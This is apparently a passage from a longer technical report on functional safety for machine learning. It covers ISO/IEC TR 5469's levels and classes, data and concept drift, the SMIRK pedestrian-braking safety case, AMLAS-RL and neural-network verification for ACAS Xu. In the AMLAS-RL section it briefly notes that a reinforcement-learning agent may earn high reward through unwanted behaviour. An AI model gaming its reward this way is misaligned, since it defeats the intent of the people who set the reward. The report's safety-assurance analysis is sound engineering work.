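| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A model that diagnoses wear in the brake |
| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates code for the stop logic |
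| B2 | Used only to develop a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps to write the brake diagnosis |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model that sets the pace of work, and so how often hands reach in |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A program that forecasts orders for spare parts |

Applying these levels requires some judgement. ISO/IEC warns that the evaluation of a diagnostic model can change with its role, because the model may be one of many minor contributors to safety or the only means of detecting a failing brake.

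The **technology class** describes how far known methods can establish that the component is safe:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the component using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** the existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** the existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows a set of additional methods that would be.

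The class depends largely on where the model's parameters come from and whether anyone can understand them. A simple linear function whose parameters an engineer sets by hand belongs in class I. A model with learned parameters can also belong there if engineers analyse and verify the parameters afterwards, but the parameters of a deep neural network are usually too complex for that. One component can contain elements of different classes. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's calculations are ordinary software and fall in class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in class II or III.

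Together, the level and the class determine what developers can do.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | When the model may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing risk reduction concepts and additional requirements suited to the level | No sufficient methods known | During development only |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Also during operation |

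A model may therefore learn during operation only at level D. Verification applies to the behaviour that engineers tested, and a model that continues to learn gradually moves away from that behaviour. However, ISO/IEC calls the table an example, and elsewhere in the report it only advises developers to consider learning systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C.

### Three systems in a robot cell

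Suppose an industrial robot works in a fenced cell that a worker enters several times a shift to bring parts. The manufacturer wants to use three AI systems.

The first is a camera model that stops the robot when a person enters. It belongs to level A1 because it is part of the safety function and stops the robot without anyone's approval. It is in class II if the developers can find suitable methods for every safety property it needs. Otherwise it is in class III, and they should use a conventional device such as a laser scanner. Whatever its class, the model must not keep learning from the people it detects during operation.

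In the second system, a laser scanner stops the robot, and a model predicts when the worker will approach. The model moves the robot away early, so the scanner has to intervene less often. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. The level also covers techniques that reduce risk further, provided the risk stays acceptable if they fail. The scanner therefore has to be dependable enough without the model.

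Designers could break this condition without noticing. Suppose that, for a different hazard, they choose the SIL 2 emergency shutdown from the earlier example, which may fail once in 500 demands. They rely on such a model to keep demands down to one in 10 years. If the model stops working and demands return to one a year, they should expect an accident every 500 years, ten times the tolerable rate. Because the model has become part of the risk reduction, it no longer fits level C.

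The third system is a scheduling assistant that sets the order of the robot's jobs. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can send the robot only job numbers. This fits level D, so the assistant can belong to any class and continue to learn in service. But the isolation has to cover the effects of its decisions as well as its access to the controller. If the assistant chose a sequence of jobs that made the worker enter the cell twice as often, it would raise the demand on the scanner and belong in level C. The designers could prevent this by limiting how many manual jobs it may schedule per hour.

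### From desired properties to acceptance criteria

For systems that existing standards cannot fully cover, ISO/IEC proposes a **three-stage realization principle**. The stages are data acquisition, knowledge induction (training and contributions from human experts) and the processing that generates outputs. For the camera model, these are photographing the cell, fitting the parameters to the photographs and evaluating each new picture. The principle supplements the development life cycle so that developers examine the data as well as the software.

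At each stage, developers start with desirable properties, such as robustness. They divide each property into topics, find methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria from those methods. A criterion might be an upper limit on the model's estimated uncertainty. Finally, they write an overall argument that these criteria are consistent with a general rule for acceptable risk. Two such rules are ALARP, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and the French GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as a comparable existing one.

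One of the two worked examples in TR 5469 concerns a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse. The designers separate its navigation from its safety functions, which include an emergency stop, a speed limit and a protective stop. Only the protective stop uses machine learning. Cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates how far away each point is. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view and signals the motor to stop if anything is too close.

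The network and its depth image belong to level A1. Engineers can validate the rest of the chain using existing standards, so only this part needs the new procedure. The properties ISO/IEC identifies for it include specifiability, robustness and verifiability, as well as whether the network will still work if the warehouse differs from the training environment. A table shows the stages at which each property matters. Robustness, for example, matters when the robot acquires images and when the network processes them.

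The example then goes through verifiability in the processing stage.

| Question | What the developers define | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the network perform? | What counts as a correct output, and the range of inputs to evaluate | Performance measures for pixels, images, sequences and the whole dataset |
| How does this relate to standards for safety sensors? | Links between the network's measured performance and the criteria in those standards | Documents that trace the requirements |
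| Is the verification process itself accurate? | Tests that vary several factors together, an independent process, checks on the tools | Test plans, independently reviewed results, statistical analysis |
| When is verification complete? | The amount and type of data, and how often to refresh them | Stopping criteria set in advance |

ISO/IEC puts the network in class II, reasoning that the same analysis can identify methods for the other properties. The example does not include those analyses or any numerical limits. A real project would have to decide, for instance, how many centimetres off the depth estimate may be at three metres, and how often it may exceed that error.

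The other example, a car's camera system, is more concrete on one point, the labelling of training images. Two people independently mark the lane boundaries in every image, pixel by pixel, and a third person repeats the work on a random 10 percent of the images. An assessor can check whether developers have done this, although the example gives no reason why 10 percent is enough.

### Why verification is hard

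TR 5469 lists several reasons why the usual ways of checking software work poorly for trained models. One is that no specification exists before training. The training data and the loss function take its place.

Developers also cannot separate a model's behaviours. In conventional software, they usually address each hazard with its own measure and test each measure separately. In a trained model, all the measures share the same parameters, so if developers add pictures of kneeling people and retrain the robot cell's camera model, they have to test for all the hazards again. They also cannot be sure how much any one group of pictures contributed to the result.

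Test coverage is also harder to establish for a trained model. Testers of conventional software design some tests from the problem description and others from the structure of the program. This is efficient because the program's structure roughly matches the problem's, which is not true of a trained model. For example, testers of conventional safety software measure whether their tests have executed every statement and branch. A neural network usually has no branches, so it performs much the same multiplications and additions for every picture. A single picture could therefore execute nearly all of the code without showing how the model responds to another.

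A frozen model is deterministic, but its results can seem random because nobody can predict its output for a picture that differs slightly from those already tested. ISO/IEC points out that this unpredictability makes tests based on a program's internal structure less useful.

#### Data drift and concept drift

Even a thoroughly tested model can become less safe without changing, because the world around it changes. **Data drift** means that the distribution of the inputs *x*, written P(x), is no longer the same in operation as it was in training. In the robot cell, this could happen when winter light falls through the windows or a technician replaces a camera with a newer type. The correct answer for each picture is still the same, but the model now receives pictures on which nobody has tested it. Sometimes the developers caused the mismatch by choosing training data that never represented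 the real conditions. They can correct this by collecting better data and retraining.

**Concept drift** is a change in P(y | x), the distribution of the correct output *y* given the input *x*. ISO/IEC's example is a model that judges from distance measurements whether an operator is far enough from a machine. If the factory speeds up the machine, the safe distance grows but the sensor readings stay the same.

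Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot needs 0.5 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.8 metres before it stops, so the model learns that a distance of 1 metre is safe. If the factory then runs the robot faster and it needs 0.8 seconds to stop, the person covers 1.28 metres, and 1 metre is no longer safe. A monitor that checks only for unusual sensor readings would not detect this change. ISO/IEC's definition obscures this because it describes concept drift as accompanied by a change in the inputs, although the inputs in its own example do not change.

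Developers can monitor the inputs for data drift. To find concept drift, they also need to compare the outputs with correct answers, or control changes to the machine so that nobody raises its speed without reviewing the model. Once they find drift, they usually have to retrain the model. At levels A1 to C, they must do this outside operation and verify the new version before installing it in the machine. ISO/IEC therefore recommends planning updates from the earliest design stage, including how to recognise when it is safe to update and how to detect a failed update.

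### What developers can do

One approach is to extract an understandable description of the model's behaviour. If this succeeded completely, engineers could treat the model as class I. ISO/IEC considers this the more difficult approach and says it is currently impractical to require sufficient explanations for every class II system. A heat map showing which parts of a picture influenced a decision can help engineers find mistakes, but other parts of the network may work in ways the map does not explain.

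Most of the advice concerns the alternative, which is to examine how developers built and tested the model. They start from the hazard analysis and check four things about their data:

- whether it includes every safety-relevant scenario that the analysis identified
- whether the test data for each risk cover all reasonable variations of the situation
- whether there are enough test data for each situation, and whether they are diverse enough
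- whether the model's answers remain stable under variations that a person would consider unimportant

Testing every variation quickly becomes unrealistic. If the developers of the camera model consider five attributes (posture, clothing, lighting, direction of approach and carried object) with four values each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. **Pairwise testing** requires only that every pair of values from different attributes occurs together at least once, which takes sixteen well-chosen combinations. The developers still need many pictures of each combination, and they may miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values coincide, such as a kneeling posture, dark clothes and poor lighting. ISO/IEC therefore suggests stricter coverage for more serious risks.

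Developers also have to choose suitable performance measures. If 50 of 50,000 test pictures show a person, a model that always answers "clear" is 99.9 percent accurate but misses every person. TR 5469 advises developers to use several measures, including one for mistakes that affect safety. It also suggests including rare but severe events in the data more often than they occur in reality, in proportion to their risk.

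Simulation allows developers to test situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. They can send thousands of virtual people into the path of a virtual robot, but they have to show that the simulator is realistic enough for such tests. To do this, they compare its results with tests on the real machine, which also reveal effects that are difficult to simulate, such as hardware delays. After installation, incident reports supply further scenarios for testing.

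ISO/IEC prefers that developers design the system to stay safe when the model fails, for example through a backup or supervising function, rather than rely on a better model alone.

#### Reviewing the old list of techniques

An annex to TR 5469 examines whether the techniques in the software part of IEC 61508 apply to AI. Many do, since an AI system also contains a good deal of conventional software. Developers can still track versions, test interfaces and measure response times.

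The difficult entries mostly concern the model itself. Developers can apply coding standards to its libraries, but hardly to its parameters. Formal proof works only for parts of the system. Limits on software complexity need a new measure, such as the number of nodes, connections or layers, because lines of code are a poor measure of a network's complexity.

A goal such as "detect all pedestrians" is too general to trace, just as "do not hit pedestrians" was too general to test. The annex suggests breaking detection down into smaller requirements, as standards for sensors that detect people already do. For example, a requirement could be that a certain number of pixels or measurements must return a value within a stated tolerance. Developers can test such requirements whether or not the sensor uses AI.

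The annex is useful as a checklist, but it often says only that a technique is "applicable to AI technology elements as well". It says this about testing at the boundaries of an input range, for example, without explaining how to apply the technique to a camera model, whose input images have no obvious boundaries. The annex notes elsewhere that adequate coverage of the input space can be difficult to achieve. It also marks the old entry on AI for fault correction as under review for future editions of IEC 61508.

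### A limited treatment of attacks

TR 5469 distinguishes between two kinds of malicious input. Some inputs break the software, for example by overfilling a memory buffer, and the report refers developers to existing IT security standards for these. Others leave the software working correctly but cause the model to compute a wrong answer, and the established standards are not sufficient for these. The report describes several defences, but it covers only how to keep the safety function effective during an AI-specific attack, not how to control the malicious action itself.

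According to two short notes, the properties that make a system resilient to attacks "are contradictory to" those that ensure functional safety. The notes give no example and leave the matter to "a higher level of system suitability considerations". A conflict could arise if engineers fit a camera-controlled press with a filter that removes manipulated patterns from the images. If the filter takes 0.1 seconds, a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers another 0.2 metres in that time, so the protected zone has to begin farther from the tool. But the two aims don't always conflict. ISO/IEC itself recommends training methods that make a model more robust against both random noise and deliberate manipulation.

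ISO/IEC says that it can be appropriate to omit protection against attacks if the only possible victims are also the possible attackers. This advice seems risky for factories, where it could apply to an operator who tricks the camera in order to work faster. Functional safety requires engineers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and bypassing a safety device to save time is a familiar form of it. The operator's role in causing the danger therefore doesn't justify leaving the camera unprotected.

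### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC is now preparing a third edition of IEC 61508 that uses the technology classes. In the 2025 draft of Part 1, which IEC published for comment, the scope includes class I software, and class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III software appears in the scope only through a note that engineers can apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs software of any class.

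The draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear. Its scope lists all three classes without the condition for class II, in a sentence that is missing words. IEC may have made an editing mistake, but someone who read only Part 3 could conclude that the standard allows class III software for safety functions.

TS 22440 is a three-part specification with the same title and subject as TR 5469. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for the project, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with the functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples. According to BSI, experts from the AI and functional safety committees are writing the series together.

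Neither IEC 61508 nor TS 22440 has completed this process. IEC circulated the draft of Part 3 of IEC 61508's third edition in February 2025 for a vote that closed that May, and registered a final draft on 1 June 2026. The project entries for Parts 1 and 3 list both as in development and give 13 November 2026 as the close of voting. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the edition. The association's members help revise the standard, but the association dates the 2025 draft to early 2026, so its schedule may be unreliable.

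TS 22440 seems to be further behind. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024, and voting closed in April 2026 on a committee draft of Part 3, an early version that experts still expect to change. If IEC publishes its new edition first and keeps the condition for class II, developers of class II software may have to wait for the requirements that would let them use it.

IEC lists only modest changes related to AI for the final draft. Part 1 clarifies the scope and refers to external guidance. The list for Part 3 does not mention AI. It includes a separate annex on "data driven systems", but this may have little to do with machine learning, since the corresponding annex in the 2025 draft was about systems that engineers configure with application data.

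Security also remains mostly outside the standard. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a 2022 message to a mailing list on system safety, a participant in the revision complained that an earlier draft had "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity, and said he had reduced his involvement because of how the revision handled the issue. The 2025 draft requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis, but refers to other standards for protection against them.

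### Are the classes precise enough?

ISO/IEC describes its overview of the levels and classes as qualitative. A model belongs in class II rather than class III if developers can find methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, but TR 5469 does not specify how strong the evidence for those methods must be. Two assessors could therefore put the same camera model in different classes. A new verification method could also move a model from class III to class II without any change to the model.

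This vagueness is tolerable at the start of a project. The developers of the robot cell can see from the classification that the scheduling assistant needs isolation and that the camera model needs much more work. Nobody has the data to justify exact numerical boundaries, and they would not improve those decisions. The vagueness is more serious at the end, when an assessor has to decide whether the camera model is safe enough to use.

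The missing connection to the SILs becomes a problem here. ISO/IEC states that the required level of safety does not depend on whether a system uses AI, so if the protective stop needs SIL 2, it still needs it with a camera model. But TR 5469 does not specify how much test data, coverage or robustness would support a claim of SIL 2. The note in the IEC draft does not help either, because hardware that meets SIL 2 can reliably run a poor model.

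Testing alone is unlikely to close the gap. For a function in continuous use, SIL 2 allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the limit, developers need e^(−λT) to be at most 0.05, which gives

T ≥ 3.0 / λ = 3.0 / 10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours

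That is about 342 years of operation without a dangerous failure, or 125 days for a thousand robots running around the clock. SIL 3 requires ten times as long. The calculation also assumes that future conditions resemble the test conditions, which drift can make untrue. After retraining, the developers would have to repeat the test unless they could justify using the earlier results.

Nobody proves the safety of conventional software in this way either, as defenders of the present approach can point out. Its developers follow techniques that IEC 61508 grades by level, and assessors accept careful work as evidence. The closest equivalent to this grading in TR 5469 is an annex that sorts measures for data and robustness into low, middle and high requirements. For robustness, the low group includes standard precautions against fitting the training data too closely. The middle group adds training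 with manipulated inputs, and the high group adds calculating how much an input can change before the model's answer changes.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not link these three groups to the four SILs, and most of its annex comes from an earlier publication. A link would need evidence that models developed with the stricter measures cause fewer dangerous failures in service, and TR 5469 contains no such data. The requirements in TS 22440 may eventually provide a grading. For now, the developer and the assessor of a camera model have to agree on how much evidence is enough for the particular machine it is used in, and the developer has to justify that amount in an assurance case.

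## A safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system

A **safety case** is an assurance case about safety, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this camera model recognises people within 50 metres". Evidence is something people can check, such as a test report, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

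In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they believe was the first complete and fully open safety case for a learned component in a driver assistance system. The system, SMIRK, brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, rules out any use in real vehicles. The safety case covers only the problems that machine learning adds. RISE assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262 and that somebody else can vouch for the external software tools. The safety case also excludes attacks, such as tampering with the training data, because ISO 21448 does not cover them.

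### One pedestrian on a country road

SMIRK has a small operational domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road between open fields, in clear daylight, with clean sensors and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could produce a complete safety case.

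In a workshop, the project partners identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, with a high risk of death, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake hard when no pedestrian is in the way, which they call **ghost braking**. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The main safety requirement addresses both hazards by stating that SMIRK must start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The two halves of this requirement conflict, because a stricter check before braking prevents some ghost braking but also rejects some real pedestrians.

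SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. A radar detects an object, and conventional software calculates the time to collision.
2. If this is less than 4 seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of simple rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
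5. If the pedestrian passes all the checks, the car brakes at full power.

At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, which fits the 80-metre range that appears in most of the requirements.

The network in step 2 is YOLOv5s, a freely available detector with about 7.5 million parameters. It draws a box around each possible pedestrian and gives each box a confidence score. SMIRK ignores boxes that score below 0.448.

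The network in step 3 is an **autoencoder**, and its job is to find out-of-distribution inputs. One half compresses the contents of the box, *x*, to about 3 percent of their original size. The other half tries to rebuild the picture from what is left, giving *x′*. Training makes the difference between the two small for pictures like those in the training data. An unfamiliar object should come out worse, so SMIRK measures the average squared difference over all *m* pixel values:

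e = (1/m) · Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²

If *e* is above 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it. The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed too little of the image to stand out, so they switched to the contents of the box.

The autoencoder runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it can prevent braking but cannot find a person the detector missed. A rejection lasts for the rest of the encounter, so one wrong rejection can leave the driver to brake without the system's help. Borg and colleagues switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres because it could not reliably tell people from cylinders at that range.

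### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), combines a development process with reusable patterns for the safety argument. Developers write one part of the argument in each of six stages. SMIRK's developers needed 34 items, including requirements, datasets, test logs and the arguments.

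In the first stage, **scoping**, developers decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet. Borg and colleagues assigned both hazards to that component. The rest of the argument assumes the hazard analysis was correct, so a hazard overlooked in the workshop would probably be missing from every later stage.

In the **requirements** stage, the team turned the two hazards into numbers that a tester can check. For example, the detector must recognise at least 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres. The team took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of accidents, and confirmed by experiment that it suited SMIRK. Reviewers from the partner organisations then inspected the requirements, first individually and then together. They noticed that people's size and appearance were missing, and the team added both. The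 requirements still do not cover people who sit or lie on the road.

The data came from the simulator, which offers eight suitable human figures. Scripts moved each figure through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and five simple shapes through 20 scenarios each. The team split the data by figure so that the final test would use figures that had not been used to develop the model.

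| Dataset | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | casual man, business casual woman, business man | cylinder |
| Internal test | casual woman, business casual man | sphere, cone |
| Verification | business woman, child, male construction worker | cube, pyramid |

This makes the last test harder, but it also means the model trained without any child or construction worker figures. The team checked the balance of ages and genders across all eight figures, one of which is a child, so the check is weak evidence about the three figures used for training.

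In the **learning** stage, the developers trained the detector and tested it on the internal test data. It made 0.42 false detections per 100 images within 80 metres, above the limit of 0.1. Most of the false detections were of cones. The developers kept the detector and relied on the autoencoder, which reduced the rate to 0.012.

Engineers from Infotiv, a project partner that had not worked on the model, carried out the **verification** on 208,884 images. They counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. A box around only part of a person can therefore count as a false detection, even though the car would be right to brake.

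| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone fails the third of the four requirements as Borg and colleagues first wrote them, and the detector with the autoencoder fails the fourth. In their table of results, however, the limit for the fourth requirement is 3 percent, and the verification team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

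In the last stage, **deployment**, the developers tested the whole braking system in the simulator. Six attributes, such as the pedestrian's speed and the car's speed, gave 2,430 combinations. Pairwise testing reduced these to 25 scenarios, and the developers added 13 with shapes instead of people. They then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10 percent in the numerical values. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes.

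In two of the 25 original scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, a person 15 metres away walked diagonally towards the car, which slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its original speed of 16 metres per second. Both tests count as passed because the criterion was whether SMIRK started to brake. That is a fair test of the detector, but an assessor of a real car would also have to ask how many such collisions are acceptable.

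### How the claim about ghost braking could fail

One claim in the safety case is that SMIRK rejects objects unlike its training data and so avoids ghost braking. The evidence looks strong. Within 80 metres, the detector alone made 330 false detections in the verification data, roughly half of them pyramids and half children. The autoencoder removed all the false detections of shapes. Most of the 23 that remained were distant children whose predicted boxes did not overlap enough with the true ones, and braking for a child is not ghost braking. Tests of the complete system in 13 scenarios with shapes, and in 13 variations of them, also support the claim.

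The argument depends on cubes and pyramids being representative of the objects a car might mistake for a person. On a real country road, these objects include deer, signposts and bushes. In the simulator, hardly anything in the background changes except the clouds, and Borg and colleagues name this lack of variety as a main limitation of their data. The radar's task was also easy, because all the human figures reflected its signal like a human body, while all the shapes reflected it like a simple sphere. More realistic reflections might have changed the results of the system tests.

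The claim also has a drawback that shows in the results for individual groups. The autoencoder added 2,762 missed detections in the verification data, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were in images of men. The only man in that dataset was the construction worker. With the autoencoder, SMIRK missed him in almost 4 percent of his images, compared with 0.1 percent for the business woman. This is probably because nobody in the training data was dressed like the construction worker.

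The autoencoder correctly detected that the construction worker was unlike the training data, but SMIRK wrongly treats unfamiliar as meaning "not a pedestrian". Road workers are the people most likely to stand on a road in unusual clothing. Borg and colleagues included them in the operational domain and require SMIRK to recognise pedestrians whatever they look like. The overall results still pass because the 7 percent limit for missed pedestrians is generous and the other two pedestrian figures caused few misses at short range.

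A designer could add more varied clothing to the training data, which would help with this worker but leave the next unfamiliar outfit untested. Raising the threshold for *e* would reject fewer people but also let more shapes through. SMIRK could also warn the driver or brake gently when the detector and the autoencoder disagree, but the gentle braking would need its own hazard analysis.

### What failure-free testing can prove

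A limit of 7 percent on missed images is far above the failure rates that functional safety allows. Closing the gap by testing for longer would take a very long time, as the example of the robot cell showed. If a system runs for *n* independent hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on *p*, its probability of failing in any one hour, is about 3/*n*. A bound of one in a million therefore takes 3 million hours, or 342 years on one system. If one failure occurs during the test and the developers leave the system unchanged, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours. If they correct the fault, they have a new version and must start the count again.

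The system tests of SMIRK could prove little about rare failures. SMIRK started braking in all 50 runs with pedestrians. If these runs had been random samples of real encounters, the same formula would give an upper bound of about 3/50, or 6 percent, on its probability of failing to brake in an encounter. But the team chose 25 of the runs to cover certain combinations, and the other 25 were slight variations of those.

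The verification data contain far more images, but images are not independent tests either. SMIRK missed the pedestrian in about 2 percent of the images within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, the share of five-image sequences with two or more misses would be

1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 · 0.02 · 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.4%

The measured share was 2.3 percent, about six times as high. Misses cluster because consecutive images show the same person in the same clothes from nearly the same angle. A thousand images of one encounter therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand images of different encounters.

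#### Why software has no failure rate of its own

IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic because a program, unlike a relay, does not wear out. Its faults are present from release, and the same is true of faults in SMIRK's frozen parameters.

This changes the meaning of *p*, which for a relay describes the part itself under given conditions. For software, *p* describes how often inputs from its surroundings trigger a fault, so it can change even when the software doesn't.

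Suppose a manufacturer tests a braking system for 3 million hours in a country where road workers wear blue, and it never fails. The manufacturer then sells the system, with the model's parameters unchanged, in a country where road workers wear orange. Each car there has a worker in its path once every 1,000 hours, and the model misses one worker in ten. The failure rate is now one in 10,000 hours, a hundred times the bound from the test.

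The calculation is still useful if the test hours are a fair sample of future use. That is a separate claim, which needs evidence about roads, weather, clothing and drivers. Adding vehicles shortens the test only to the extent that they meet different situations. A thousand cars that drive the same road on the same sunny afternoon will mostly repeat one another's results. IEC 61508 avoids relying on such a test by calling for suitable development techniques, and AMLAS extends this approach to data and training, but neither provides a way to calculate failures per hour from the techniques used.

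### From labelled pictures to trial and error

AMLAS assumes that developers train a model on a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent instead tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. There are no labelled pictures for a reviewer to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) therefore presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS for this kind of training.

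The largest change is in the data stage. Developers write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of assembling three datasets. If the agent learns in a simulator, the simulator supplies the data, so the developers have to show that the simulator imitates the real machine accurately and covers the machine's surroundings. In the learning stage, they also record the reward function, because an agent may earn a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. The requirements also change. Developers have to judge whole sequences of actions, because it is hard to say whether one turn of a wheel is safe.

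Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in at most 10 percent of missions. A separate team wrote the verification plan, which the developers could not see while they worked. The plan included 250 missions that started close to the obstacle.

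| Measure | Limit | Internal test (1,000 missions) | Random verification (500) | Start near obstacle (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both random tests but failed to meet two of the three limits when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advised going back to the data stage, so the method kept an unready system from being deployed, as a safety case should.

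The numbers support the verdicts only weakly. In 250 missions, chance alone can shift a success rate by about six percentage points either way, so 57.6 percent is weak evidence that the true rate is below 60. Likewise, 60.8 percent in 500 missions is weak evidence that the true rate is above 60. The limit of 20 time steps applies to every mission, but the test results are averages, and many missions could exceed 20 even when the average is 15.5.

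Lee and colleagues look at a wider range of AI systems, including language models, drawing on a review of 112 studies. They argue that traditional safety cases rely on the system staying the same after the assessor approves it. Developers of large AI models often discover what a model can do only after training. A supplier may also update a model without telling the company that uses it, and evidence about the old version may no longer apply. Lee and colleagues propose templates that list each claim's conditions and the events, such as retraining, that require new evidence.

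SMIRK avoids most of these problems because its two networks are small and frozen. Retraining it with pictures of construction workers would raise one of them, since the verification results apply to the old parameters. Lee and colleagues demonstrate their approach on a government system that evaluates tenders, so the templates still need to be tested on a machine that can injure people.

### Confirmation bias and recorded doubts

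People who argue that a system is safe are likely to look for evidence that it is, and to read unclear results in its favour. A safety case seems prone to this confirmation bias because its top claim is the conclusion that the developers want. The developers also choose the tests and usually have a deadline.

Some details of SMIRK support this objection. The limit for sequences with repeated misses is 1 percent in the requirements and 3 percent in the results. Two collisions count as passed tests. Borg and colleagues say they included one data requirement, for examples with and without pedestrians, partly to pre-empt questions from safety assessors. The paper reports all of this openly, and none of it is evidence of bad faith, but a reader trying to show that SMIRK was unsafe would have started with the construction worker.

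One reply is to make doubt part of the safety case. Engineers call a recorded doubt about a claim or its evidence a **defeater**. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), practitioners often struggle to find defeaters systematically, because safety cases contain unstated assumptions that can lead to false confidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for the purpose, built around six questions. A card for SMIRK might look like this:

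| Question | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| What is in doubt? | The claim that SMIRK recognises pedestrians whatever they look like |
| Why does it matter? | One rejection can prevent braking for the rest of an encounter |
| Who examined it? | A reviewer from outside the project |
| When does it arise? | When a pedestrian wears clothes unlike those in the training data |
| Where does it apply? | In the autoencoder, at distances from 10 to 50 metres |
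| How should the team respond? | Add work clothes to the data and test again; other unfamiliar clothes remain a risk |

The form helps because an empty field is easy to notice, and because the remaining risk stays on record after the team has responded. But somebody still has to raise the doubt by comparing the results for men and women and asking why they differ. A team that wants to finish can also fill its cards with minor worries.

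The other reply is independent review, and SMIRK had some. The inspections improved the requirements, and the engineers who verified the model had not built it, but the inspectors and these engineers all belonged to the same project. Because the industrial partners were worried about liability, the project also removed most of the information about who had contributed what, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how independent the checks were.

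Publication probably did more for SMIRK than either of these checks. Anyone can download the code and data, and a reader who compares the list of requirements with the table of results can see the discrepancy between 1 and 3 percent. Manufacturers rarely have a reason to publish this much, so an assessor of a commercial system would need a contractual or legal right to see the same material. The assessor would also need time to use it, since the verification engineers had both the requirements and the results and still reported that SMIRK had met every requirement.

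## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, from proof to runtime monitoring

SMIRK's engineers tested its detector on more than 200,000 images, but a test covers only the inputs tried. For much smaller networks, researchers can prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of an early prototype whose networks were about ten times larger than the largest that earlier methods could handle.

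### From a score table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. ACAS X is the next generation, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft. Its designers treated an encounter as a decision under uncertainty rather than writing a rule for each situation. They computed a score for every manoeuvre in every situation, balancing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. The aircraft looks up these scores in a table during flight, but the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for current avionics.

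Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. They first used one network and later 45 small ones, which together need less than 3 megabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the small networks run about as fast as a table lookup, and the compressed system performed as well as the table in simulation.

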